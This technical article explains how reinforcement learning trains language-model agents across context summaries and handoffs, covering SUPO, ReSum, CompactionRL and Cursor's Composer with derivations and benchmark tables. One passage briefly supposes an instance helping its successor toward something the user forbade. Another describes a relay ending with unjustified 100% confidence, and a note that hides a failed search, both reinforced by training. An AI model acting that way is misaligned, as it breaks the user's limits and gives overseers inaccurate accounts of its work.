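# Reinforcement learning across context summaries and handoffs between AI instances

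## Context limits, summaries and reinforcement learning

A language model can read only so much text at once, and an agent that writes software or searches the web for hours produces far more than that. When the text no longer fits, the program running the model has it write a summary, removes most of the earlier text, and continues from the summary. Sometimes the program gives the summary to a new copy of the model instead. At first developers did this only with models that were already trained. Since 2025 several groups have also used reinforcement learning to train models across these breaks, rewarding the text before a break based on results that come after it.

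*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to fix a TypeError in main.py. The model reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The long test output pushes the accumulated text past the context limit, so the agent has to shrink it. The shortened text needs to keep the details of the failing tests, or the agent may never complete the repair. It also needs to record the patch, because the agent may otherwise forget that it had already settled on one.

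Suppose the summary is good and records the request, the change on line 42 and two tests that still fail. A new run of the model starts with only the task and this summary, fixes the remaining failures, and the whole test suite passes, which earns a score of 1 in training. Both runs contributed to this result, since the first found the fault and wrote the summary, but the first run's text ended before any score existed. If only the second run gets credit, nothing in the training improves the summaries. If both get equal credit, training can also reward mistakes in the first run. Had the first patch been wrong and the second run discarded it, the same score of 1 would have counted in favour of the wrong patch.

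### From one window to a relay

The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can accept as input in one call. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a context window of a million tokens. The usable limit is often lower, because models reason worse as their input grows. Agents also compact their context before the window is full. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does so at about 95% of capacity, according to *Context Compaction Research* (2025), a survey of coding tools by the developer badlogic.

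The agent is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out the tool calls that come back (such as reading a file or running a command), appends the results and sends the longer text again. The model can use only the text that the program includes in the current call. Many programs keep the full transcript on disk and could write a new summary from it before every call. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, a single query to Fable 5 would then take about 26 minutes and cost about $13. Deployed agents therefore carry the shortened text forward, and each later summary condenses the one before it.

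Each run of a model on one context is an *instance*. A run that restarts from a summary counts as a new instance, even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same. A *boundary* is the point between two instances where earlier text disappears and work continues from something shorter. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary so that the same task can continue. A *handoff* passes unfinished work to a fresh instance, which did not do the earlier work but gets a note or record of it. The instance that continues the work is the *successor*, and the whole chain of instances, up to the one that delivers the result, is a *relay*.

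The choice between compaction and handoff matters in practice. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes compaction as the same agent continuing on a shortened history, and a "context reset" as a fresh agent starting from a structured handoff. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Compaction did not fix this well enough, so Anthropic used context resets, which did. The habit largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic stopped using the resets.

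### When a continuation and a takeover are the same thing

An engineer can describe the same run as the old agent continuing with a shortened history or as a new agent starting with a note, but the choice may make no difference to the training algorithm. A language model computes next-token probabilities from its weights and the text it is given, so the same weights and text produce the same probabilities under either description. A training update uses those probabilities and the reward. It has no other input that records whether the instance is "the same one" as before, so both descriptions lead to the same update.

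This holds only while the text is the same, and compaction prompts differ in whether they present the summary's writer and reader as the same model. Codex asks the model to "create a handoff summary for another LLM", and the successor's copy opens with "Another language model started to solve this problem". *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic prompt that asks for a summary "so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task". In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), the successor reads that the summary was "written by you before a context reset". Training on one wording could in principle teach habits that do not show up under another. For instance, a model might learn to check another model's notes more carefully than its own. A handoff to a different model breaks the equivalence altogether, because the weights change as well.

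The next instance also usually receives more than the summary. Codex keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's recent messages. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the last two turns word for word, where a turn is one response from the model together with the result that came back. In Anthropic's coding set-up, agents pass each other files, including a plan of the whole product. In the TypeError case, the patched main.py is still on the disk. The first instance thus affects its successor through both the note and the state of the work, and a reward for the final result covers both without separating them.

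### Learning from a final score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. In a relay, the rollout includes the text of every instance, and the boundaries between instances divide it into *segments*. The score is often an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. For example, *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if the final answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise.

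The usual way of turning such a score into a change of weights is the *policy gradient*. "Policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a rule that gives every possible next action a probability. For each thing the model wrote, the training program works out which small change of weights would have made it more probable. It then applies that change in proportion to how well the attempt went, or applies it in reverse if the attempt went badly. On average the change points in this direction:

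$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a_t$ is what the model wrote at step $t$, $s_t$ is the text in front of it at that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gave to writing $a_t$. After a boundary, $s_t$ begins with the task and the summary and no longer contains the old history. $A_t$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline. The raw reward could be used instead, but training would be noisier. On an easy task, nearly every attempt earns 1, so training would reinforce good and bad habits alike, and only the rare failures would help distinguish them.

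Where does the baseline come from? In GRPO (group relative policy optimization) it comes from the model's other attempts. The model tries the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage that *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

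Suppose two of eight attempts at the TypeError repair pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. In the plain form of the method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In a passing relay, the patch, the summary and the successor's last edit would all get 1.7, regardless of what each contributed.

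PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually trains a second model, the *critic*, to estimate from the text so far how much reward is still to come. An action gets a positive advantage if it leaves the prospects better than the critic had estimated, and a negative one if it leaves them worse. Different parts of one rollout can therefore get different credit, provided the critic's estimates are good. The critic is about the same size as the first model, so it takes substantial extra memory and computation. PPO also uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to shift a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update. GRPO keeps the clipping and changes only the advantage, which is why *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "a purely reward-side substitution".

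Rollouts with more compaction boundaries tend to finish later, and GRPO cannot compute any advantages until the slowest rollout in the group finishes. This is one reason Li and colleagues chose PPO for CompactionRL, their method for training across these boundaries.

### Summaries at use time and summaries in training

A model can also be prompted to summarize its context, with no change to its weights. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested such summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It compared them with a simpler method that kept the model's reasoning and actions but blanked out all but the most recent tool outputs. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model tested, the agent solved 53.4% of the issues with its full history, 53.8% with summaries and 54.8% with blanked outputs. Both methods cut the cost by about half. With Gemini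 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the solve rate fell from 40.4% to 31.4% with summaries and to 36.4% with blanked outputs. For these 2025 models, prompted summaries were not clearly better than deleting old tool outputs.

In that set-up, the weights were never updated based on results, so the summaries could not improve, though there was room for them to. Li and colleagues kept one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the coder and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. Success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% with the worst summarizer to 55.5% with the best. With GLM-4.7-Flash's own summaries it was 50.5%, near the bottom of that range.

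When summarization is part of training, the model writes a summary at each context boundary in a rollout and continues from it. The final reward is then used to update the weights that produced both the summaries and the work that followed. Lu and colleagues' SUPO is an early published method of this kind. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announces the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows and mentions internal runs of more than 24 hours, but gives no details of the rewards.

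*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) provides a useful comparison for judging how much the final reward achieves by itself. It compares two ways of training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO, one using a 128,000-token window without compaction and the other using a 32,000-token window with compaction.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Search questions (BrowseComp-Plus) | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|
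| Long window, before training | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Long window, after GRPO | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Short window with compaction, before training | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Short window with compaction, after GRPO | 58.2% | 46.8% |

Training across context boundaries raised the compacting agent's score on the search questions by 17.5 points. Not all of that gain can be attributed to better summaries, since the long-window model, which never summarized, gained 14.6. The long-window model's lead over the compacting agent is more relevant. It shrank from 8.5 points to 5.6 on search but grew from 4.0 to 8.7 on coding, where the final reward barely changed the compacting agent's score. These results come from one small model and two benchmarks, but they suggest that a reward at the end of a series of contexts is a weak way to teach a model to work well across the boundaries between them. Training without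 boundaries doesn't solve the problem either, since the model trained on the long window did considerably worse when a shorter one forced it to summarize.

### Reward, behaviour and aim

Such training also raises the question of what, if anything, a model comes to care about. Distinguishing three things helps to answer it.

The engineers determine what the reward depends on when they set up the training. In the TypeError case, it depends on the state of the test suite after the successor has finished, so the first instance's text gets credit for work that another instance did. Engineers can observe the model's behaviour, such as whether its notes contain the file paths and the failing tests. The model's aims are harder to establish, because they concern what it would go on pursuing if circumstances changed, and quite different aims can produce the same behaviour.

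An instance might write the note about line 42 and the two failing tests because it values what its successor will achieve. It might want the repair finished and not care which instance finishes it. It might only be following the instruction to write a useful summary, as it would any other instruction. Or it might want the score. In training, all of these instances write the same note and earn the same reward of 1. The policy gradient is computed from texts, probabilities and advantages, and it has no term for an instance's reason for writing the note.

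So the fact that an instance's reward depends on its successors doesn't by itself show that the instance values their results. The tasks add little evidence that it does, because in an ordinary relay the successor is doing the job that the user gave the first instance, and helping the successor is almost always the same as doing the job.

However, an instance whose only goal is to do its own task can act differently from one that values whatever its successors achieve. The successor might be about to start something unrelated, so that writing it a careful note would only delay the present user. The instance might learn that nobody will grade the successor's result. Or the successor might be heading towards something that the user has forbidden, which the first kind of instance has no reason to help with, though the second might.

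## How a final reward reaches the text written before a summary

The instance that wrote the first summary has stopped running by the time the relay receives its score, but the training program has stored everything that instance wrote. The program then uses the score to make the stored text of every segment more or less probable in future attempts.

Lu and colleagues derived this update for SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization), which they posted in October 2025. The conference version, *Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026. Newer papers compare their methods with SUPO. *ContextPilot* (2026) retrains it on two smaller search models, and *ECHO* (2026) uses it as the main baseline for a method that rebuilds the context from selected earlier turns instead of one summary.

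### From a full context to a fresh one

SUPO treats the whole relay as one decision process. As before, $s_t$ is the text in front of the model at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it writes. A tool then returns the result $o_t$, and $c_t$ is the text with both $a_t$ and $o_t$ added. The program also has a length threshold $L$ and a fixed prompt $v_{\text{sum}}$ that asks for a summary. It builds the next state by this rule:

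$$
s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}c_t & \text{if } |c_t|<L \text{ and } s_t \text{ does not contain } v_{\text{sum}}\\(c_t,\,v_{\text{sum}}) & \text{if } |c_t|\ge L \text{ and } s_t \text{ does not contain } v_{\text{sum}}\\(s_1,\,a_t) & \text{if } s_t \text{ contains } v_{\text{sum}}\end{cases}
$$

While the text is shorter than $L$, the program appends each action and its result. When the text reaches $L$, the program also appends the summary prompt. The model then writes the summary, and the program discards everything except the summary and the original task $s_1$. In the TypeError case, $s_1$ is the user's request. The long test output pushes the text past $L$, and the successor starts from the request and the note about line 42.

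In the experiments, $L$ is 95% of the context window. A single tool result, such as a whole web page, can push the text far past this threshold before the program checks its length. SUPO's code therefore departs from the rule by dropping the last action and its result before asking for the summary. This keeps each segment close to the intended length, but the model has to write the summary without the result of its last call.

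The prompts differ by task. For function-calling problems, the model receives a notice that the history is too long and an instruction to keep what matters "to ensure that you can continue solving the problem". For web research, the model fills in a template with the user's query word for word, a checklist of verified and pending points, findings with their sources, known dead ends and the exact next tool call. That prompt also includes the warning "This summary will be your sole context for continuing this task."

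A rollout ends when the model gives its final answer, when it reaches $H$ steps (100 in the first paper's experiments), or when the text fills the context window again after the model has already written $S$ summaries. A relay can therefore have at most $S+1$ segments. Lu and colleagues call the window length times $S+1$ the *effective context length*, which is roughly the total text a relay can process.

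### Why one score multiplies everything

The derivation is short. A rollout $\tau$ has the probability

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of drawing this task and $\mathbb{P}$ covers both the tools' results and the rule for building the next state. The weights $\theta$ appear only in $\pi_\theta$. The expected reward is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible rollouts, and its gradient follows from the identity $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term without $\theta$ drops out. This leaves the reward times the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all the steps of the relay.

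Now let $t_1,\dots,t_I$ be the steps at which the model wrote its summaries, with $t_0=0$ and $t_{I+1}=T$. Grouping the same sum by segment gives the policy-gradient theorem:

$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_T,a_T)\sum_{i=1}^{I+1}\ \sum_{t=t_{i-1}+1}^{t_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid s_1,\,a_{t_{i-1}},\,a_{t_{i-1}+1},\,o_{t_{i-1}+1},\dots\big)\right]
$$

Here $a_{t_{i-1}}$ is the summary that segment $i$ inherits (the first segment has none), and $a_{t_i}$ is the summary it writes, or the final answer in the last segment. The 2025 paper's printed formula mistakenly puts the summary's term inside the sum over the other actions, which would count the summary once for each of them. The general step in the paper's proof counts it only once, as does the formula on the poster for *Beyond the Context Window*.

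The final reward applies even to an edit made three summaries earlier, because the weights affect the expected reward only by changing how probable each output is. If an early edit or summary becomes more probable, every rollout that contains it becomes more common, so the scores of those rollouts count for more in the expected reward. When there are also rewards during a rollout, the update for an action can leave out those that came before it, since the action cannot have influenced them. A single reward at the end comes after every action, so it cannot be left out for any of them.

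The summary is first an output, with its own gradient term, and then part of the successor's input. The program treats that input as fixed text, so no gradient flows back through the summary's words. The successor's work affects the summary's probability only through the number $R$. A single relay therefore doesn't show which sentence in the summary helped, and training has to find that out by comparing many relays.

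The set-up assumes that a tool's result depends only on the text and the latest action, but a real successor also inherits things that may not be recorded in its text, such as a changed disk or a running counter. The theorem still holds, and the gradient keeps the same form, because the disk's behaviour doesn't depend on $\theta$ either.

### Two notes

Suppose that the first instance writes note A with probability $p$ and note B otherwise. Its successor succeeds with probability 0.8 after note A and 0.3 after note B. Let $p$ be a logistic function of one parameter, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$. The expected reward is $0.8p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.5p$, and its gradient is

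$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=0.5\,p(1-p)$$

which comes to 0.125 at $p=0.5$. The theorem gives the same answer from the first instance's side. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$, so the average of reward times gradient is $0.8\,p(1-p)-0.3\,(1-p)p$. Training pushes the model towards note A although the first instance never sees how the story ends.

If we score the first instance only on its interim progress, such as how many tests pass when it stops, and this score $m$ is the same whichever note it writes, the average becomes $m\,p(1-p)-m\,(1-p)p=0$. On average, training on this score then favors neither note, no matter how much the choice affects later work.

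The 0.125 is an average over relays whose contributions differ in direction. At $p=0.5$ there are four possible outcomes. The last column uses the advantage instead of the raw reward, with the expected reward of 0.55 as the baseline.

| Note and result | Probability | Update from raw reward | Update from advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.40 | +0.500 | +0.225 |
| A, failure | 0.10 | 0 | −0.275 |
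| B, success | 0.15 | −0.500 | −0.225 |
| B, failure | 0.35 | 0 | +0.275 |

A positive number makes note A more probable. Both columns average 0.125, but the baseline cuts the standard deviation of a single update from about 0.35 to about 0.22. Even with the baseline, one relay in four changes the probability in the wrong direction, because the successor failed despite a good note or succeeded despite a poor one. Updates for a real summary are much noisier, because it is one of an enormous number of possible summaries and shares its reward with dozens of other actions.

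The gradient also depends on the factor $p(1-p)$. If the model writes note A only 2% of the time, the gradient drops to 0.0098, about a thirteenth of its value at $p=0.5$. Final rewards therefore reinforce a kind of note slowly if the model rarely writes it. The gradient is smaller too when the successor can make up for a bad note. If the successor could recover the missing facts from the files and succeed 70% of the time after note B, the gradient at $p=0.5$ would be 0.025.

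The example holds the successor fixed, but in SUPO the same model writes and reads the note, so training can also raise the 0.3. For instance, it can make the successor more likely to rerun the tests before relying on a vague note. A better final score might therefore come from better notes, better reading of notes, or better work within each segment.

### Relays as training data

Existing training software expects one continuous text per attempt. SUPO therefore splits each attempt after every summary and passes the segments to the software as separate texts. Each segment begins with the task and any inherited summary, and ends with a new summary or the final answer. This is valid because, by the theorem, the gradient is a sum over segments. MEM1, an earlier method, instead trains on the joined history of the whole run. On the web-research task, SUPO uses batches of 32 questions with eight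 attempts each, which gives 256 rollouts and up to 768 segments. If the segments don't divide evenly into mini-batches, the program adds dummy segments that don't affect the weights.

The objective is GRPO's clipped one, summed over all the segments:

$$
\mathcal{J}_{\text{SUPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sum_{i=1}^{I^j+1}\sum_{t,\ell}\min\big\{\rho^{j}_{t,\ell}\hat A^j,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho^{j}_{t,\ell},0.80,1.28)\,\hat A^j\big\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{T^j\le H,\ I^j\le S\}\right]
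$$

The index $j$ runs over the $G=8$ attempts at a task, $i$ over the segments of an attempt, $t$ over the model's outputs in a segment, and $\ell$ over the tokens in an output. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and $Z$ is the number of tokens the model wrote across the group. The advantage $\hat A^j$ has no index for the segment or the token, so an early summary gets the same advantage as the attempt's final answer.

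Lu and colleagues tested an alternative that computes the group's mean and standard deviation over segments instead of whole rollouts. If one of four attempts succeeds after three segments and the others fail within one segment each, the mean reward over rollouts is 0.25, and every token of the success gets an advantage of about 1.7. Over segments, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so the mean rises to 0.5 and the advantage falls to 1. A success that needed many summaries thus raises the group mean and lowers its own advantage. Lu and colleagues conjecture that this is why the alternative did worse than computing over whole rollouts, scoring 42.1% against 47.7% on function calling and 49% against 53% on web research.

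The last factor in the objective, the *overlong mask*, is 0 for any rollout that runs out of steps or summaries before giving an answer, so nothing in that rollout becomes more or less probable. Without the mask, such a rollout would score 0 and usually get a negative advantage, which makes its summaries less probable even if they were good. Relays with many summaries are the most likely to run out, so the model could then learn to avoid summarizing altogether.

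Something like this happened when Lu and colleagues removed the mask. More rollouts finished within a single window, and the success rate of those that did summarize fell to zero during training. On web research, the unmasked model made 10.7 tool calls per question instead of 19.2 and answered 44% correctly instead of 53%. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because they stopped the unmasked run after three passes through the data instead of five once it had deteriorated. The collapse may also have been less complete than it appeared in the training curves. When they later allowed the unmasked model more windows, its accuracy rose from 40% with one to 53% with six, which would be unlikely if it always failed after summarizing.

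A drawback of the mask is that a relay that wastes its hundred steps going in circles receives no direct penalty. Under the published formula, its zero still lowers the group's mean, so the attempts that finished score higher relative to it, but none of the aimless steps becomes less probable.

### What SUPO achieved

The main experiments compare SUPO with ordinary GRPO in a single window.

In CodeGym, the model solves a programming problem by calling the supplied functions one at a time, without writing code. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 12,800 of these problems and tested it on 128 others that need more calls on average. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of documents to search. They trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct on 730 of the questions and held out the other 100. The later version adds an experiment with the same Seed model on SWE-bench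 Verified, the set of real software issues described earlier. The SWE-bench figures below come from Lu and colleagues' poster.

| Task | Method | Window × maximum segments | Before training | After training | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | GRPO | 32K × 1 | 32.0% | 44.5% | 52.1 |
| CodeGym | SUPO | 4K × 8 | 32.8% | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO | 64K × 1 | 28.0% | 39.0% | 6.7 |
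| BrowseComp-Plus | SUPO | 64K × 3 | 31.0% | 53.0% | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GRPO | 32K × 1 | 43.6% | 48.0% | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SUPO | 32K × 10 | 46.8% | 55.0% | 74.9 |

CodeGym is the only task where both methods can process the same total amount of text, and SUPO's lead there is four problems out of 128. That is too small to establish that SUPO is better, though matching GRPO with a context window one-eighth the size is useful. On the other two tasks, SUPO could process three or ten times as much text as GRPO, so its larger gains there combine the effects of training across summary boundaries and having more text to work with.

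Lu and colleagues partly separated the two in a further test on BrowseComp-Plus, where they varied how much room the trained models had when answering.

| Model | One 64K window | Up to three 64K windows | One 192K window | Up to 24 64K windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 31% | 30% | 37% |
| Trained with GRPO | 39% | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| Trained with SUPO | 35% | 53% | 52% | 60% |

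When both models get three windows, the SUPO model leads the GRPO model by 10 points, so the extra room at test time accounts for only four points of the original 14-point lead. In a single 192K window, where neither model writes summaries, SUPO still leads by six points. Much of what it learned therefore seems to be persistence in a long search, which helps with or without summaries. The other four points of the 10-point lead may reflect better summaries, but they amount to only four questions on a 100-question test.

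SUPO's results also kept improving beyond the length it was trained on, from 53% with three windows to 60% with 24. In a single 64K window, it did worse than the GRPO model, perhaps because it had learned to rely on more room than that.

### What changed in the notes

Lu and colleagues also print summaries from before and after training. One CodeGym problem lists the heights of 13 students, numbered 0 to 12, and asks in how many pairs the lower-numbered student is shorter. The model can compare only one pair per call. Before training, the first instance stopped after comparing students 3 and 6. Its note gave the count so far, 28, but not which pairs the instance had checked. The successor resumed at students 7 and 8, continued from there and submitted 43, but the right answer is 57. After training, the note gave a count of 41 and listed students 5 and 7 as the next pair to compare. The successor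 resumed at that pair, and the attempt scored 1.

The authors attribute the improvement to the recorded position, which clearly helped, but the untrained relay had also miscounted. Checking every pair in order up to students 3 and 6 gives 33, so the first instance had already skipped some pairs when it wrote down 28. A note with the right position would have led the successor to a different wrong answer. Training on the same final reward improved both the counting and the note.

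The shared reward can reinforce mistakes along with useful work, as it could in the case of a research question that asked for a historic building meeting nine criteria, including walls between 0.5 and 0.9 metres thick. Before training, the model wrongly answered Fort St. George. After training, the first instance found Ahsan Manzil, a palace in Dhaka, and its note listed two things left to check, the wall thickness and a president's year of birth. The second instance settled the year of birth but couldn't find the thickness. Its note listed no dead ends and gave a search for the wall thickness as the next action. The third instance tried again, found no measurement, and answered Ahsan Manzil with a stated confidence of 100%. The answer was right and scored 1. When a sequence of instances like this earns a positive advantage, the training update makes the useful first note more probable,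 along with the second note's failure to mention a fruitless search and the unjustified confidence at the end.

### Composer's self-summaries

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its own coding model, Composer, in much the same way. Cassano and Rush call the method self-summarization in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a company post from March 2026. When Composer's context reaches a fixed length, the program inserts a request for a summary. The model uses scratch space to think about what to keep, then writes a shortened context. It continues from that text and some state that the program tracks, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far. On hard tasks it often repeats this loop several times.

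Cassano and Rush also apply the final reward as SUPO does, to "all tokens produced by the model in the chain". They say this makes the summaries in successful runs more likely and summaries that lost critical information less likely. That is true on average, but with the same noise as in the two-note example, where runs with the poor note still succeed 30% of the time. They don't explain in the post how Cursor computes the advantage or what it does with runs that never finish.

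Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned compaction prompt. That prompt is thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries average more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush tested both on hard tasks from CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark, triggering compaction at 80,000 tokens and then at 40,000. In both settings, self-summarization halved "the error from compaction" compared with the tuned prompt. They don't define this error, but presumably it is the performance lost by compacting.

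Halving the loss with a fifth of the text is a substantial improvement and useful to Cursor in practice. It is less direct evidence about the effect of the final reward, because training, the prompt and the length of the summaries all changed together. The comparison also lacks a version of Composer trained on the same long tasks without credit for its summaries.

The post also prints one summary in full. The task, from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, is to compile the game Doom for a simulated MIPS processor so that it runs and saves each frame as an image. An early version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, at one point summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. According to the summary, the simulator numbers its system calls in a non-standard way, so an ordinary C library won't work. The summary lists the compiler settings and the changes to the simulator, including a patch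 that returns zero for invalid memory reads and so "can hide bugs". It also notes that the program still always ends up in its abort routine and never saves an image, and suggests finding what calls that routine and trying a larger memory setting.

The heading for this unfinished work is "What's still broken / to do for the next assistant", and the summary marks the changes to the simulator as "important for the other assistant", though the reader would be the same model. The short prompt, as Cassano and Rush quote it, doesn't mention another assistant, so the wording probably came from the model. It is unclear where the model got it. Composer 2 builds on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and may have inherited the phrase from it. Prompts such as Codex's, which requests a summary "for another LLM", could also have been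 in its training data. Without a summary from before the training, one can't tell whether the final reward made such phrases more common.

Very different aims can produce the same note, so its wording is weak evidence of what the model values. The shared reward would reinforce that wording in any successful run, even if the wording made no difference to the result.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

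The *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) repeats, in almost the same words, OpenAI's claim that the model was "natively trained" to work across context windows. The phrase could equally mean a final reward shared by the whole relay, a separate reward for summaries, or plain imitation of good continuations from compacted text. The benchmark results don't help distinguish these. OpenAI reported 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7% for GPT‑5.1‑Codex, but the new model also used a higher reasoning setting.

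SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI released GPT‑5.2‑Codex in December 2025, it credited context compaction for better performance on long tasks. As reported, this is a claim about the product and doesn't describe a reward or training procedure.

In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that repeated compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option that would become the default within weeks. It doesn't disclose whether training rewarded the notes for later results. If training did, the search function would have changed what the model could learn from the reward. A successor that can look up a missing test result depends less on the note, which reduces the difference in reward between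 good and bad notes, as in the two-note example when note B was recoverable.

Anthropic's account of compaction and context resets, discussed earlier, describes the program around the model but not how the company trains for them. Cursor states which tokens get the final reward but does not describe the rest of the algorithm.

GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, is the most fully documented case among large released models. Li and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning used CompactionRL, which they had first tested on two smaller models, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.7-Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, the method raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 7.0 points to 66.8% and GLM-4.7-Flash's by 5.5 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gains were 3.1 and 6.8 points respectively. These results don't establish how much CompactionRL contributed to GLM-5.2. Like SUPO, CompactionRL trains the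 summaries and the work together, but it uses a critic to estimate each token's advantage, whereas SUPO gives every token in the relay the same advantage.

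## How credit is divided between the segments of a run

SUPO gives every token of a relay the same advantage, so training makes a good summary less probable when its successor fails, and a poor one more probable when its successor succeeds anyway. These errors average out over many relays, as they did in the two-note example, but the averaging takes longer as relays grow. Jiang and colleagues point out that a summary affects the score through many later actions, and perhaps through further summaries. Each of those steps adds randomness unrelated to the summary.

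### ReSum: a shared result and a fixed summarizer

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to write the summaries. The paper first appeared in September 2025, a few weeks before SUPO. The agent searches the web until its 32,000-token window is nearly full. The summarizer, ReSumTool-30B, then condenses the history, and the agent restarts from the question and the summary. Wu and colleagues trained the summarizer beforehand to imitate more than 9,000 summaries by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept it fixed while the agent learned.

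The training method, ReSum-GRPO, computes one advantage for the whole rollout and copies it to every segment, as SUPO does. But the agent doesn't write the summaries, so the update treats them only as input and doesn't change their probability. Training on the final reward can still improve how the agent searches before a summary, which determines what the summarizer has to work with, and how the agent uses the summary afterwards. It can't improve the summarizer, although a better one can raise accuracy substantially. Before any reinforcement learning, the largest agent answered 12.2% of the questions in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model as its summarizer and 18.8% with GPT-OSS-120B.

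Wu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes on 1,000 questions and tested them on three benchmarks. The most useful comparison is with agents they trained by ordinary GRPO in a single window and then tested with the same summarizer. ReSum-GRPO did better in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in one, with an average lead of 2.4 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from practice on longer searches, because training allowed 60 tool calls per question with ReSum-GRPO and only 40 with ordinary GRPO.

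### CompactionRL's relay

In CompactionRL, which Li and colleagues posted in July 2026, the agent writes its own summaries. The working context holds 64,000 tokens for GLM-4.7-Flash and 80,000 for GLM-4.5-Air. When a run reaches the limit, the program prompts the agent to summarize everything except the last two turns. The next segment starts with the task, the summary and those two turns word for word. A run can include up to three summaries, so it can span up to four context windows.

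The prompt asks for nine kinds of information, including errors and how the model dealt with them, pending tasks and the current state of the work. It tells the writer to make the summary complete enough for "the next model" to continue from, which suggests a handoff. The successor, however, reads that it is continuing an earlier session that ran out of context.

The training algorithm is a version of PPO developed for long agent runs in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). It can train on each attempt as soon as that attempt finishes. GRPO waits for the slowest attempt in a group, and other updates may change the model in the meantime, so the attempts that finished early come from an outdated version.

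Z.ai used both methods to train GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a different reason for Z.ai's move from GRPO to PPO: the team had cut long attempts into pieces and could not easily average them. SUPO shows that one can still average over whole attempts, so the waiting seems the stronger reason.

CompactionRL is "single-rollout" in the sense that it doesn't need to compare attempts at the same task with one another, because the critic supplies the baseline. The model can still try each task more than once. The GLM-4.5-Air experiment used 11,092 attempts at 1,405 tasks, or about eight per task. The critic starts as a copy of the model with an extra output for its estimate, and Li and colleagues update it twice for every update of the model.

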